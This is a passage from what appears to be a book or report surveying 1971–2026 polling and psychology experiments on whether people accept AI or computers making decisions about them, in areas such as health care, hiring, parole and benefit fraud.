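The Rutgers survey used a quota sample of online volunteers, balanced by gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, and there is some evidence that the sample contains too many people who like computers. Twenty-seven percent of its respondents use AI every day. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April, 18% said they used AI tools daily or more often. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed a probability sample of 1,320 adults, 16% had used AI almost every day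 in the past month.

The three questions differ a little, but the gap is large. Frequent users tend to have a higher opinion of AI, so the true share of Americans who would let it decide alone is probably lower than the Rutgers figure. Bogus respondents would also raise the figure, since few sincere people give that answer.

Of these decisions, hiring has the longest recent survey record. In a Pew survey reported by Tech Brew (2023), 71% of Americans opposed using AI to make the final hiring decision and 7% favoured it. Three years later, support was still under 10% in the Rutgers survey, which used a different sample and question. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people at making hiring recommendations has hardly changed since 2023, while the share who think so has fallen by seven points for driving a car and five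 points for medical advice.

People are particularly doubtful about letting AI make decisions with a moral side. In the YouGov poll, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 32% trusted it to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. Each question began "How much do you trust artificial intelligence (AI) to…?" Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar result in a web survey of 2,519 adults, which they describe as nationally representative. Only 22% agreed that generative AI systems, the kind that write text or make pictures, can make the right decisions without human supervision, while 53% disagreed.

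In the same survey, 65% agreed that such systems should themselves be held accountable for the consequences of their decisions. This is an odd demand, since a program can't be fined or imprisoned. Perhaps many respondents were thinking of the companies behind the systems, or wanted someone to be responsible.

### Health care, task by task

The best evidence on how opinion varies by task comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026). Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from its randomly recruited panel between 22 and 28 June, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. For each of eight tasks, people could say they were open to AI doing it alone, open to it if a human did a final review, or not open to it at all. The figures below are percentages, and the remaining respondents in each row were unsure or gave no answer.

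| Task | AI alone | AI with a final human review | Not open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation for patients | 26 | 52 | 12 |
| Appointment booking | 29 | 44 | 18 |
| Prescription refills | 17 | 53 | 21 |
| Note-taking at appointments | 13 | 56 | 23 |
| Analysis of scans | 6 | 60 | 26 |
| Explanation of lab tests | 8 | 53 | 31 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | 47 | 41 |
| Decisions on insurance claims | 5 | 38 | 46 |

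Of the uses of AI that Pew asked about, deciding insurance claims was the most unpopular, though many people would call it paperwork. Slightly more people would accept AI's help with a diagnosis, even though a wrong one can be fatal. One possible reason is that an insurer can save money by refusing a claim, whereas a doctor and patient usually want the same thing. We can't tell from Pew's question whether respondents had this in mind.

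Human review is the most popular answer for all eight tasks except insurance. Some of this support may be shallow. Even for scheduling an appointment, 44% want a person to check AI's work, though most of them would presumably not demand that of an ordinary online booking form. People often choose the middle option when a survey offers one, and "AI, but with a human check" is an easy compromise for someone who hasn't thought much about it. This tendency less easily explains the small numbers in the first column, since people were free to choose that answer.

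Doubts about AI's ability do not fully explain why people reject AI diagnosis. In the YouGov poll, 43% said that AI is already at least as good as professionals at diagnosing medical conditions, while 38% said it is worse. Only 3% of Pew's respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own. Each YouGov respondent rated a random 15 of 22 abilities, so fewer people answered about diagnosis than took the poll, and the two samples differ in other ways. These differences could hardly produce a 40-point gap.

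Many people who think AI is as good as a doctor must therefore still want the doctor. Their reason may be dignity, but they could also reasonably believe that the machine and the doctor would each catch some of the other's mistakes. Experiments can separate such reasons better than polls can.

Doubts about AI's skill probably matter more in court. Only 20% of YouGov's respondents thought AI was at least as good as professionals at judging court cases, and 57% thought it was worse. Some 26% expected it to be at least as good in ten years, while 52% still expected it to be worse. For choosing job candidates, 32% rated AI at least as good as people now, and 37% expected it to be in ten years. Most of the public apparently doesn't expect the much more capable parole system imagined for Daniel.

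### Benefit fraud and personal control

Ruth's case looks different when a survey describes the system's purpose instead of its effect on her. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 members of Pew's panel. Asked how big a role AI should play in various tasks, 70% said it should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in government benefits claims, and 61% said the same about identifying suspects in a crime. About two-thirds wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

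The 70% of Americans who wanted AI to play at least a small role in searching for fraud may not all accept the refusal of Ruth's advance. "At least a small role" includes picking out claims for a caseworker to look into, and no more than about a third of people wanted AI to play a big role in anything on the list. The phrase "searching for fraud" also makes people think of someone who is cheating. Support might well have been lower if the question had mentioned that 70 of every 100 people with Ruth's score are honest.

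Kennedy and colleagues also found that about six in ten people said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had and 21% were unsure. Nearly three-quarters would still let AI help them at least a little with day-to-day tasks. The wish for more control is about personal control, such as being able to turn off a feature or refuse a service. A person can want that without having a view on whether officials should review a computer's decisions, so the six-in-ten figure doesn't measure support for human review.

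### Concern since 2021

Pew has tracked general concern for five years. It now asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, and offers the three answers in this table. The figures are percentages from Pew Research Center (2026).

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
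| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The 2021 question was about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with an explanation that such programs learn tasks that humans typically do. The next survey used the new wording and got almost the same result, so the change doesn't seem to have mattered much. Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Opinion has barely changed since then, although the systems have become far more capable.

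Other measures have moved more. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In 2026, Gallup found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% in 2023. None of these questions is specifically about decisions made by machines. People who are more concerned than excited may be thinking about automated decisions at a benefit office, or just as easily about their jobs or their children's homework.

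### Differences by country, age, party and use

*Stanford AI Index 2026, LLM-assisted survey analysis, and AI adoption* (2026), which summarises an annual report from Stanford University, shows that 59% of respondents worldwide felt optimistic about AI's benefits and 52% said AI products made them nervous. At least 11% must therefore have felt both. In 2025, 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly. The share was above 80% in India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, higher than in many richer countries. Among the publics surveyed, Americans had the least trust in their own government to regulate AI responsibly, at 31%.

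These figures suggest that people in several Asian, African and Middle Eastern countries are more at ease with AI than Americans are. The evidence is indirect, though, because employees may be using AI because their employer requires it. Online surveys in countries such as India and Nigeria also tend to reach people who are richer, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. And people who are glad to use AI at work may still object to letting it decide who gets parole.

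Attitudes also vary within countries. In Pew's health survey, 65% of Asian Americans were open to AI playing some part in insurance decisions, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of white and 39% of Black Americans. Richer people were more open than poorer people to AI playing a part in all eight health tasks, including prescription refills (86% compared with 59%). Perhaps richer people expect a system to work in their favour, or can get round it more easily when it doesn't.

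The Canadian study gives reason to be cautious about such differences. Before the survey, the researchers held small discussion groups in Toronto and Montreal. The Montreal groups seemed more fearful, and some participants called the computer "la savante" (the learned one). But the survey of 1,030 people found, if anything, slightly less fear of computers in French Canada than elsewhere. The Montreal discussions also took place around the time of the kidnappings by the separatist Front de libération du Québec, so participants may have been anxious for other reasons.

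Young Americans are now among the most negative about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In Pew's health survey, 45% of under-30s expected AI to worsen patients' health, up from 29% in 2022, while older people had become more hopeful.

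These figures therefore don't support the common assumption that people mind machines less if they grew up with them. In 1975, Ahl also found that young respondents were less optimistic about computers than adults were. Job prospects may explain part of the recent change, since 75% of Gallup's youngest group now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 62% a year earlier. The figures don't show whether young people are also more opposed than their parents to machine decisions about individuals.

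In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans in the United States told the Rutgers researchers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the parties had switched places, with 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans expressing confidence. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so people may partly have been reporting their confidence in those who govern AI.

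The parties are closer on regulation, though how close depends on the question. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The gap was much wider when Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans answering "too little". That question presumably divides the parties more because it asks people to judge the present government. On risk, the parties hardly differed in October 2025, when Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society.

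People who use AI a lot think better of it, but only in some respects. Annenberg defined heavy users as people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Of these, 29% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 29% a negative one, compared with 9% and 54% of people who had not used it at all. Heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm privacy (69% and 68%). A single survey can't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or people who already dislike it avoid using it.

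### Using AI and refusing its decisions

In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. Few of them would let AI make the final decision about a loan. These findings are compatible because using a tool is a different experience from being subject to one.

Suppose Ruth, now looking for work, asks a chatbot to improve her job application. She reads its draft, deletes a sentence that isn't true, and sends the rest. She chose to use the chatbot, can see most of its mistakes, and could have ignored it. Suppose the employer's AI then rejects her application. She didn't choose that system, can't see what it got wrong, and can't ignore its decision, and the employer may never find out that it turned down a good candidate. She can consistently welcome the first use of AI and object to the second, even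 if the same program did both jobs.

People who use AI don't always approve of it. Nearly a third of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job requires them to use AI, and 48% of daily users said they were worried about it, close to the 50% of all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, says that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". People seem to want organisations to warn them about AI use. Seventy-six percent said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

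A less flattering explanation is that people like machines that save them effort but dislike machines that save other people effort at their expense. A recruiter with 900 applications to read might welcome the system that Ruth objects to. Surveys of the general public include few recruiters or loan officers, so most of the answers come from people who can imagine being refused a job or a loan.

The evidence so far doesn't favour a third possibility, that people are refusing something they don't understand and will relax as they learn more about it. The Rutgers researchers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right on average and all adults got 48%, while guessing would get about 50%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. Daily use seems to make people more confident without making them much better informed.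 Pew's figure for concern also stayed at just over half while use was spreading. Huq's suggestion that people's children may come to find machine decisions sensible could still be right, since two or three years is a short time for such a change.

Canadians in 1971 were in much the same position as Americans today. Researchers described to them 52 services that a home computer terminal might provide. About three in ten people strongly wanted a service that would question them about an illness and make a first diagnosis before they saw a doctor, and about as many wanted help calculating their income tax. In both cases, the computer would do the job for the person who turned it on.

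### Why the figures from 1971 and 2026 don't form a trend

Surveys from 1971 and 2026 asked different questions, so comparing the results below does not reliably show how opinion changed. In 1971, 54% of Americans agreed that computers dehumanise society, and in 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, which could suggest that opinion had hardly changed. Other results could suggest that confidence had collapsed: 35% of Canadians agreed in 1971 that computers can make some important decisions better than people, but only 10% of YouGov's respondents in 2026 thought AI was better than people at judging court cases.

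The second comparison fails because a Canadian could agree with the statement while thinking of any important decision, such as how much fuel an aeroplane needs, whereas YouGov specified a task that people particularly associate with human judgement. The form of the questions has also changed. People tend to agree with statements they are given, which probably raised the 54% figure. Pew now offers three answers and varies the order of the first two between respondents.

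The word "computer" also meant something different to people then. Only 13% of the Canadians reported any direct contact with one, but 72% had received something at home that a computer had printed, and about half could name bills as an example. *Latent Effects of Computer-Based Record Keeping*, from a 1973 report to the US government, describes customers getting wrong bills, unjustified demands for payment and duplicate magazine subscriptions, and having to fit themselves into a small number of boxes on forms. A clerk could note an unusual circumstance by hand on a paper record, but a computer record had no room for it unless the designers had planned for one. The report attributes the "dehumanizing" image of computers partly to this rigidity.

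Ruth would recognise the complaint, since her record has no box for the reason she moved house. But someone answering Pew's question in 2026 might be thinking of a chatbot that accepts long explanations and replies in full sentences, and might be concerned that it is too much like a person.

The Canadian researchers warned that their results were "frozen in time" and could not show trends. Measuring a trend requires asking comparable samples the same question, as Pew has done since December 2022. A pollster could put the 1971 statement to a random sample of Americans today, but they would be judging different machines from those of 1971.

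Comparing answers within one survey avoids most of these problems, because the same people answered both questions in the same month. In 1971, 53% of Canadians agreed that computers would help government and business make better decisions, while 35% agreed that computers could make some important decisions better than people. In 2026, 47% of Americans were open to AI making a diagnosis if a human did a final review, while 3% were open to AI making one alone.

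## Experiments and interviews on why people object

Many Americans think AI is at least as good as a doctor at diagnosis, but hardly any would let it diagnose patients alone. Polls don't reveal their reasons, because people who give the same answer can have different objections. Vignette experiments can test possible reasons, for example by varying how often the machine is right or whether the patient survives. The results support several explanations. People lose faith in machines after watching them make mistakes, expect them to ignore whatever is unusual about a case, and think of them as lacking minds. They also complain that machines reduce people to numbers. But in some experiments people preferred the machine.

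### The same decision by a person and by a machine

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), by the psychologists Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies with volunteers from the United States and Canada. The researchers recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and typically paid them 20 or 30 cents. In most of the studies, about 120 people read that a person would make a decision and about 120 others read that a machine would. Everyone then rated from 1 to 5 whether it was appropriate for that person or machine to make such decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether it should be forbidden from making them. The researchers reversed the last rating and combined the three, so a higher score means more approval.

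| Decision | Outcome in the story | Approval of the human | Approval of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | None given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Missile strike (either outcome) | Failure or success | 3.53 | 1.90 |
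| Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The gap over driving was very large, at 1.60 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings vary). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average reader in the human group would have been more approving than about 95% of the machine group. For the surgery that saved the child, the gap was 0.62 standard deviations, which would correspond to about 73%.

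The parole study is the closest to Daniel's case, but its comparison wasn't quite fair. The human decider was a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. The machine was CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies used for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making". Readers also learned that parole depends partly on the prisoner's remorse and the emotional testimony of victims. They might have preferred the committee simply because its members seemed to know something about prisoners.

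The surgery study described the doctor and the computer more fairly, at least in its later version. In the scenario, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or HealthComp, "an autonomous statistics-based computer system", decides to operate. In the version where Jason dies, readers also learned that the doctor had a great capacity for compassion and that the computer had none. The version where he recovers left this out, and readers still preferred the doctor. Bigman and Gray also reran the failed missile strike without mentioning compassion, and the gap was still more than a full standard deviation.

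Bigman and Gray tested whether people object to machines only because they expect them to decide badly, by telling readers how the decision turned out. In the missile study, 459 people read that either a colonel or CompNet had fired at a terrorist hiding in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. In one version, the missile missed him and killed four children on their way to school. In the other, it killed him and slightly injured a few civilians. Success raised average approval from 2.37 to 3.08, but approval remained much lower for CompNet than for the colonel, and the gap between them did not differ significantly between the two outcomes.

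This doesn't entirely rule out a concern about accuracy. Readers rated whether HealthComp should make decisions like Jason's, and a reader who learned that one operation had gone well could still expect the next to go badly. Some of the discomfort was also about the gamble itself. When Jason died, readers gave even Dr Jones 2.81, below the middle of the scale.

### Whether a machine can think or feel

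Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people want moral decisions to come from a complete mind. They asked readers to rate how much each decider could think, plan and communicate (agency) and how much it could feel things such as pain and fear (experience). Readers gave CompNet 2.73 out of 5 for agency and the parole committee 3.88. For experience, they gave CompNet 1.20, close to the lowest possible score, and the committee 3.70.

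They then used mediation analysis to estimate how large the gap in approval between the two groups would have been if readers had seen the same amount of thought and feeling in the decider. For parole, the gap shrank from about 1.6 points to about 0.6. For both versions of the surgery and for the failed missile strike, the remaining gap was indistinguishable from zero. When Jason recovered, however, only beliefs about thinking, not feeling, accounted for a detectable part of the gap.

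Mediation analysis can't show whether readers' beliefs about the machine's mind came before their objections, because nobody randomly assigned those beliefs. Readers may have disliked the machine's decision first and rated its mind lower as a result. The missile study shows some sign of this, since readers saw more mind in the decider when the strike succeeded (2.89 against 2.56), although success doesn't affect whether a colonel or a computer can feel fear.

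An extra experiment avoids this problem, but only for a human decision-maker. Bigman and Gray varied whether the colonel was described as having a high or low capacity to think and to feel. Approval of his deciding about the strike was 3.27 when his capacity to think was high and 2.71 when it was low. For his capacity to feel, the figures were 3.24 and 2.76. Readers were assigned at random, so the descriptions caused these differences. But a colonel who can't feel is alarming, and readers may not be alarmed by the same lack in a computer, which they never expected to feel.

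In another study, people listened to a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it did. Approval was 2.29 for the flat voice and 2.43 for the expressive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the expressive voice also made some people uneasy, as machines that seem almost human often do, and that this cancelled any benefit.

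The test was weak because few listeners believed the voice. They rated the emotional HealthComp only 1.95 for experience, while readers in the successful surgery study had rated Dr Jones about 4. So we don't know how people would respond to a machine they believed could feel.

### Advice and a better record

Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones, and 64 chose Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp. Pew found a similar preference in 2026 when it asked about the analysis of scans.

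The effect of skill depended on how the researchers presented it. In one version of the study, 201 people compared a computer system, HealthComp, with a human doctor, Dr Jones. When each had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of people chose HealthComp. When HealthComp succeeded 95% of the time and Dr Jones 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. The other 28% still wanted Dr Jones, although he failed five times as often.

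In the other version, each person read about only one decider. All of them learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and that this decider succeeded either 75% or 95% of the time. The higher success rate made no detectable difference to approval. HealthComp scored 2.49 overall and Dr Jones 2.94, and readers approved slightly more of an average Dr Jones than of an expert HealthComp, though that particular gap may have been chance. (The article gives 0.34 as the share of variation explained by who decided, but its other figures imply 0.034, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.)

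The separate version is closer to how most people encounter a machine's decision. Ruth got a letter refusing her £570, with no comparison of the model's mistakes and a caseworker's. If a benefit office had good evidence that its model made fewer mistakes, publishing only the model's success rate might do little to reassure her, but publishing the comparison might do more.

### Watching a machine make a mistake

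People can also turn away from a machine they were at first willing to use. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast things that had already happened, such as how well real business students had done on their course. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. In the main study, 361 people at the University of Pennsylvania either watched the model make 15 forecasts, made 15 themselves, did both, or did neither. Those who made or watched forecasts saw the right answer each time. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast that came close.

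The model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, because they had seen it make mistakes. Confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People who saw their own mistakes lost little confidence in themselves.

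The researchers repeated the experiment with a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. The model made about half as much error as people did on this task. They also had some participants choose between the model and a stranger, rather than between the model and themselves. Across the five studies, 741 people watched both the model and a human do the task, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even these 610 were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it work, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

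Before they saw any results, these participants trusted the model more than themselves, so they had no general objection to machines. Ranking states by airline passengers isn't obviously a moral task either, so the result doesn't depend on a belief that moral decisions require a mind. People seem to forgive a human mistake as an exception, but to take a machine's mistake as evidence that the machine doesn't work. This is sometimes sensible, because a program with a fault will repeat it in every similar case. But it was a poor reason for these participants to reject a model they could see was outperforming them.

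In three more experiments, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People apparently want some control over a machine's answer, and a small amount may be enough, so this wish is easier to satisfy than a wish for a decision-maker with a mind.

### The fear that one's own case is unusual

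In medicine, people may worry that a machine will treat them as an average patient, which Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) called "uniqueness neglect" in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They found that people were less likely to use healthcare from AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. Some of the researchers write in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don’t Patients Trust It?* that this reluctance extended from skin-cancer screening to pacemaker implants. People preferred a human even when the human carried a greater risk of a wrong diagnosis or a surgical complication.

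Longoni and colleagues found several results that support their explanation. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique, and the concern disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised or when the AI only supported a human decision. NYU Stern, where one of the researchers works, recommends having doctors verify and endorse what the AI suggests. Uniqueness neglect resembles Daniel's complaint about his 12 points.

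The concern also disappeared when the AI was treating somebody else, so it can't explain all of Bigman and Gray's results. Their readers had no personal stake in Jason's operation and still objected to HealthComp. Presumably some people object to machines making decisions about anyone, and others, or the same people at other times, object mainly when the decision is about them.

The psychologists Pezzo and Beckstead argued in a commentary that participants in these studies had preferred the AI whenever it outperformed the human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), agreeing that a large enough advantage could outweigh the objection. They cited a study in which people chose repeatedly among three providers that differed in type (human or machine), accuracy and price. Type influenced their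 choices most, followed closely by accuracy, while price had much less influence. The providers were right between 81% and 87% of the time, so participants never had to decide whether to give up a very large improvement in accuracy.

People's preferences also varied widely. On the scale that Longoni and colleagues used, switching from a human to a machine reduced a provider's appeal by about 30 points on average, with a standard deviation of 52. If preferences followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of people would have preferred the machine at the same accuracy and price.

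### Reducing a person to a percentage

People judged by an algorithm at work may similarly object that it leaves out whatever is hard to put into numbers. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, tested this in four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants thought the same decision about staff was less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person did. They assumed that the algorithm had left out qualitative information and the context of people's work, so its decision was based on less accurate information.

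An employer who replaces a biased manager with an algorithm may therefore find that staff consider the new process less fair. According to this account, though, employees' complaint that they are reduced to a number depends partly on what they assume the algorithm considered. An employee who had a difficult year would be right to complain if the model ignored it, but some of her objection should disappear if the model took it into account and she could check that it had.

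Interviews suggest that more information wouldn't satisfy everyone. In *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked people in Britain to consider invented decisions, about loans for example, and how an organisation might explain them. Some worried that the decisions were arbitrary or that it was wrong to generalise from other people. Others thought the process was undignified, and one of their remarks became the study's title. The remark closely resembles the 1971 survey statement that computers treat everyone as a number.

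A model that used more details about each person might satisfy participants who object to generalising, but it might not satisfy those who object to the indignity, because the result would still be a percentage. If Daniel's parole authority gave him a more accurate score of 22 and sent him home, he would probably complain less, but he might still resent how it judged him.

Binns and colleagues also tested several styles of explanation, such as telling people which factors had counted most or describing a similar past case. The style mattered mainly to people who saw more than one, while those who saw only one responded more to the decision itself. Similarly, in the surgery study, a difference in skill mattered only when people could compare skill levels side by side. This is a reason to be careful with experiments that show people several versions of something, because the comparison can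 make them care about a feature they would otherwise have overlooked.

### When people prefer a machine

People sometimes prefer a machine's judgment to a person's. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people advice on tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph or predicting how popular a song would be. People changed their answers more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate.

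These results are compatible with Dietvorst's. Logg's participants had generally not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and they were free to ignore its advice, as Ruth was when a chatbot improved her job application. In both sets of experiments, people were more willing to replace a stranger's judgement with a machine's than to replace their own.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six others, combines the results of 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. It found that people prefer AI when they think that it is more capable than humans and that the task doesn't require treating people as individuals. They preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations in those cases, and humans by an average of 0.50 in all others.

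The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also splits the tasks at the middle value of each of the two features. The table shows the average preference in standard deviations, where a negative number means people preferred humans.

| How capable AI seems | How much the task seems to need individual treatment | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| More | Less | 0.20 |
| More | More | −0.36 |
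| Less | More | −0.40 |
| Less | Less | −0.70 |

The second row is the best evidence that the objection isn't only about accuracy. People preferred a human when they wanted individual treatment, even for tasks at which they rated AI relatively highly. They objected most strongly to AI doing impersonal tasks that they thought it did badly, but this finding is less secure. In another analysis, which divided the tasks differently and left out eight extreme results, the average for such tasks was −0.47, close to the −0.43 for tasks at which AI seemed capable but people wanted individual treatment. Where AI seemed less capable and people wanted individual treatment, published studies found more aversion than unpublished ones, so the average for those tasks may be exaggerated.

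The same supplement contains some evidence against the theory that people reject machines because machines can't feel. Thirteen coders rated how much each of 93 kinds of decision involved emotion. If lack of feeling were the main problem, people should especially dislike AI in emotional tasks. But when they thought AI was less capable, they disliked it about equally in emotional tasks (−0.50) and unemotional ones (−0.53). When they thought it was more capable, they slightly preferred it in emotional tasks (0.18), though the estimate is uncertain enough that they may have had no preference. A task can involve emotion without being a moral decision, so Bigman and Gray could still be right about parole and missile strikes.

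According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection, but not for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Ruth's refusal doesn't fit neatly into either group, because searching claims for fraud is impersonal for the benefit office but personal for her.

The theory doesn't predict the results of individual studies very precisely. Even for the tasks in the first row, the researchers' estimates imply that a new study could quite easily find a moderate preference for humans. The researchers also included no studies from after 2022, so almost all participants answered before they could have used ChatGPT.

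Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of experiments and found that people preferred humans to AI by an average of only 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers argue that consumers' resistance to AI is changing rapidly, depends strongly on the context, and is often an artefact of how it is studied. The result of a new study would likely fall somewhere between a strong preference for humans (1.20 standard deviations) and a fairly strong preference for AI (0.78), so the average is a poor guide to how people would react to any particular system.

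Meta-analyses also vary in the reactions they cover. A consumer choosing a product feature is in a different position from a prisoner waiting for a parole decision. *From Tools to Agents*, which combines 287 results from over 119,000 people, therefore separates acceptance of AI as a tool from acceptance of AI as an agent that makes some decisions itself.

### Kind replies from a machine

Current AI systems can write far more sympathetically than HealthComp could speak. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people read accounts of good and bad personal experiences, along with replies, some written by people and others by GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and even when readers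 knew who had written what.

Weizenbaum expected computers always to lack compassion, but these readers rated a computer as more compassionate than experts. However, they were judging someone else's exchange, and the AI had no decision to make, so it could express sympathy without having to act on it. Daniel would want to know whether the sympathy affected the result, because a parole authority could easily attach a kind letter to the same refusal.

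People also seem to value knowing that another person cares. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies about their own emotional experiences. Participants who were told that a human had written the replies found them more empathic and supportive than those who thought they came from AI. The replies were equally good in both cases, so the difference came from what people believed about the writer.

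The two results are compatible. People can rate an AI's reply lower because it came from a machine and still prefer it if it is enough better than a human's, just as they can choose a more accurate machine over a doctor they would otherwise prefer. But the second study is closer to Bigman and Gray's question, because the participants themselves received the reply. It suggests that even if machines became much better at expressing compassion, many people would still prefer to get it from someone they believe can feel it.

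### What people do when something is at stake

Bigman and Gray acknowledge that all their cases concerned other people, and that the aversion might be weaker or stronger when readers had a personal stake. Someone paid 30 cents to read about Jason is in a very different position from a parent signing a consent form for their own child. The work on uniqueness neglect suggests one reason the aversion might be stronger, which is that people worry a machine will overlook what is distinctive about their own case.

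The objection might also be weaker in practice, because an invented case draws unusual attention to the choice between human and machine. If Ruth could get £570 from a computer today or wait three weeks for a caseworker to approve it, she might choose the computer without thinking much about its mind. She could still object to it, since her choice would show only that she needed the money. In the study of healthcare providers, price had little influence, but the prices ranged only from $20 to $60 and the choices were hypothetical.

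Some experiments have involved real choices. Dietvorst's participants lost money when they rejected the model, though never more than a few dollars. Longoni and colleagues offered 200 business students a free stress assessment, and 40% signed up when a doctor would do it, compared with 26% when a computer would. The students had little to lose by refusing, unlike a patient who needs treatment.

People's willingness to follow AI also depends on whether the news is good or bad. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies in which people were less willing to follow AI than a human when told they needed no medical care. The difference was larger among people who were anxious about their health. One explanation is caution, because a machine that wrongly tells someone to stay at home could cause her death, while an unnecessary visit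 to a doctor would only take an afternoon. An experiment that gives everyone the same diagnosis would not show how the diagnosis affects trust.

There is also some evidence from organisations. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey by Sanders and Manrodt of 240 firms, many of which didn't use algorithms for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer errors. These firms were making real decisions with money at stake, but they could have had reasons other than a dislike of algorithms. Some may have lacked the data or the staff, and the firms that used algorithms may have made fewer errors because they were better managed.

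Firms and patients can usually choose whether to use a machine, but benefit claimants and prisoners can't, so their objections would have to show in other ways. To find out whether people in Ruth's position object strongly enough to act, a researcher would have to follow them after a refusal and count how many appeal, give up or borrow the money elsewhere. The researcher would also have to compare them with similar people refused by a caseworker, which is difficult because officials rarely assign claimants to caseworkers and computers at random.

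## Automated systems that caused public outcry

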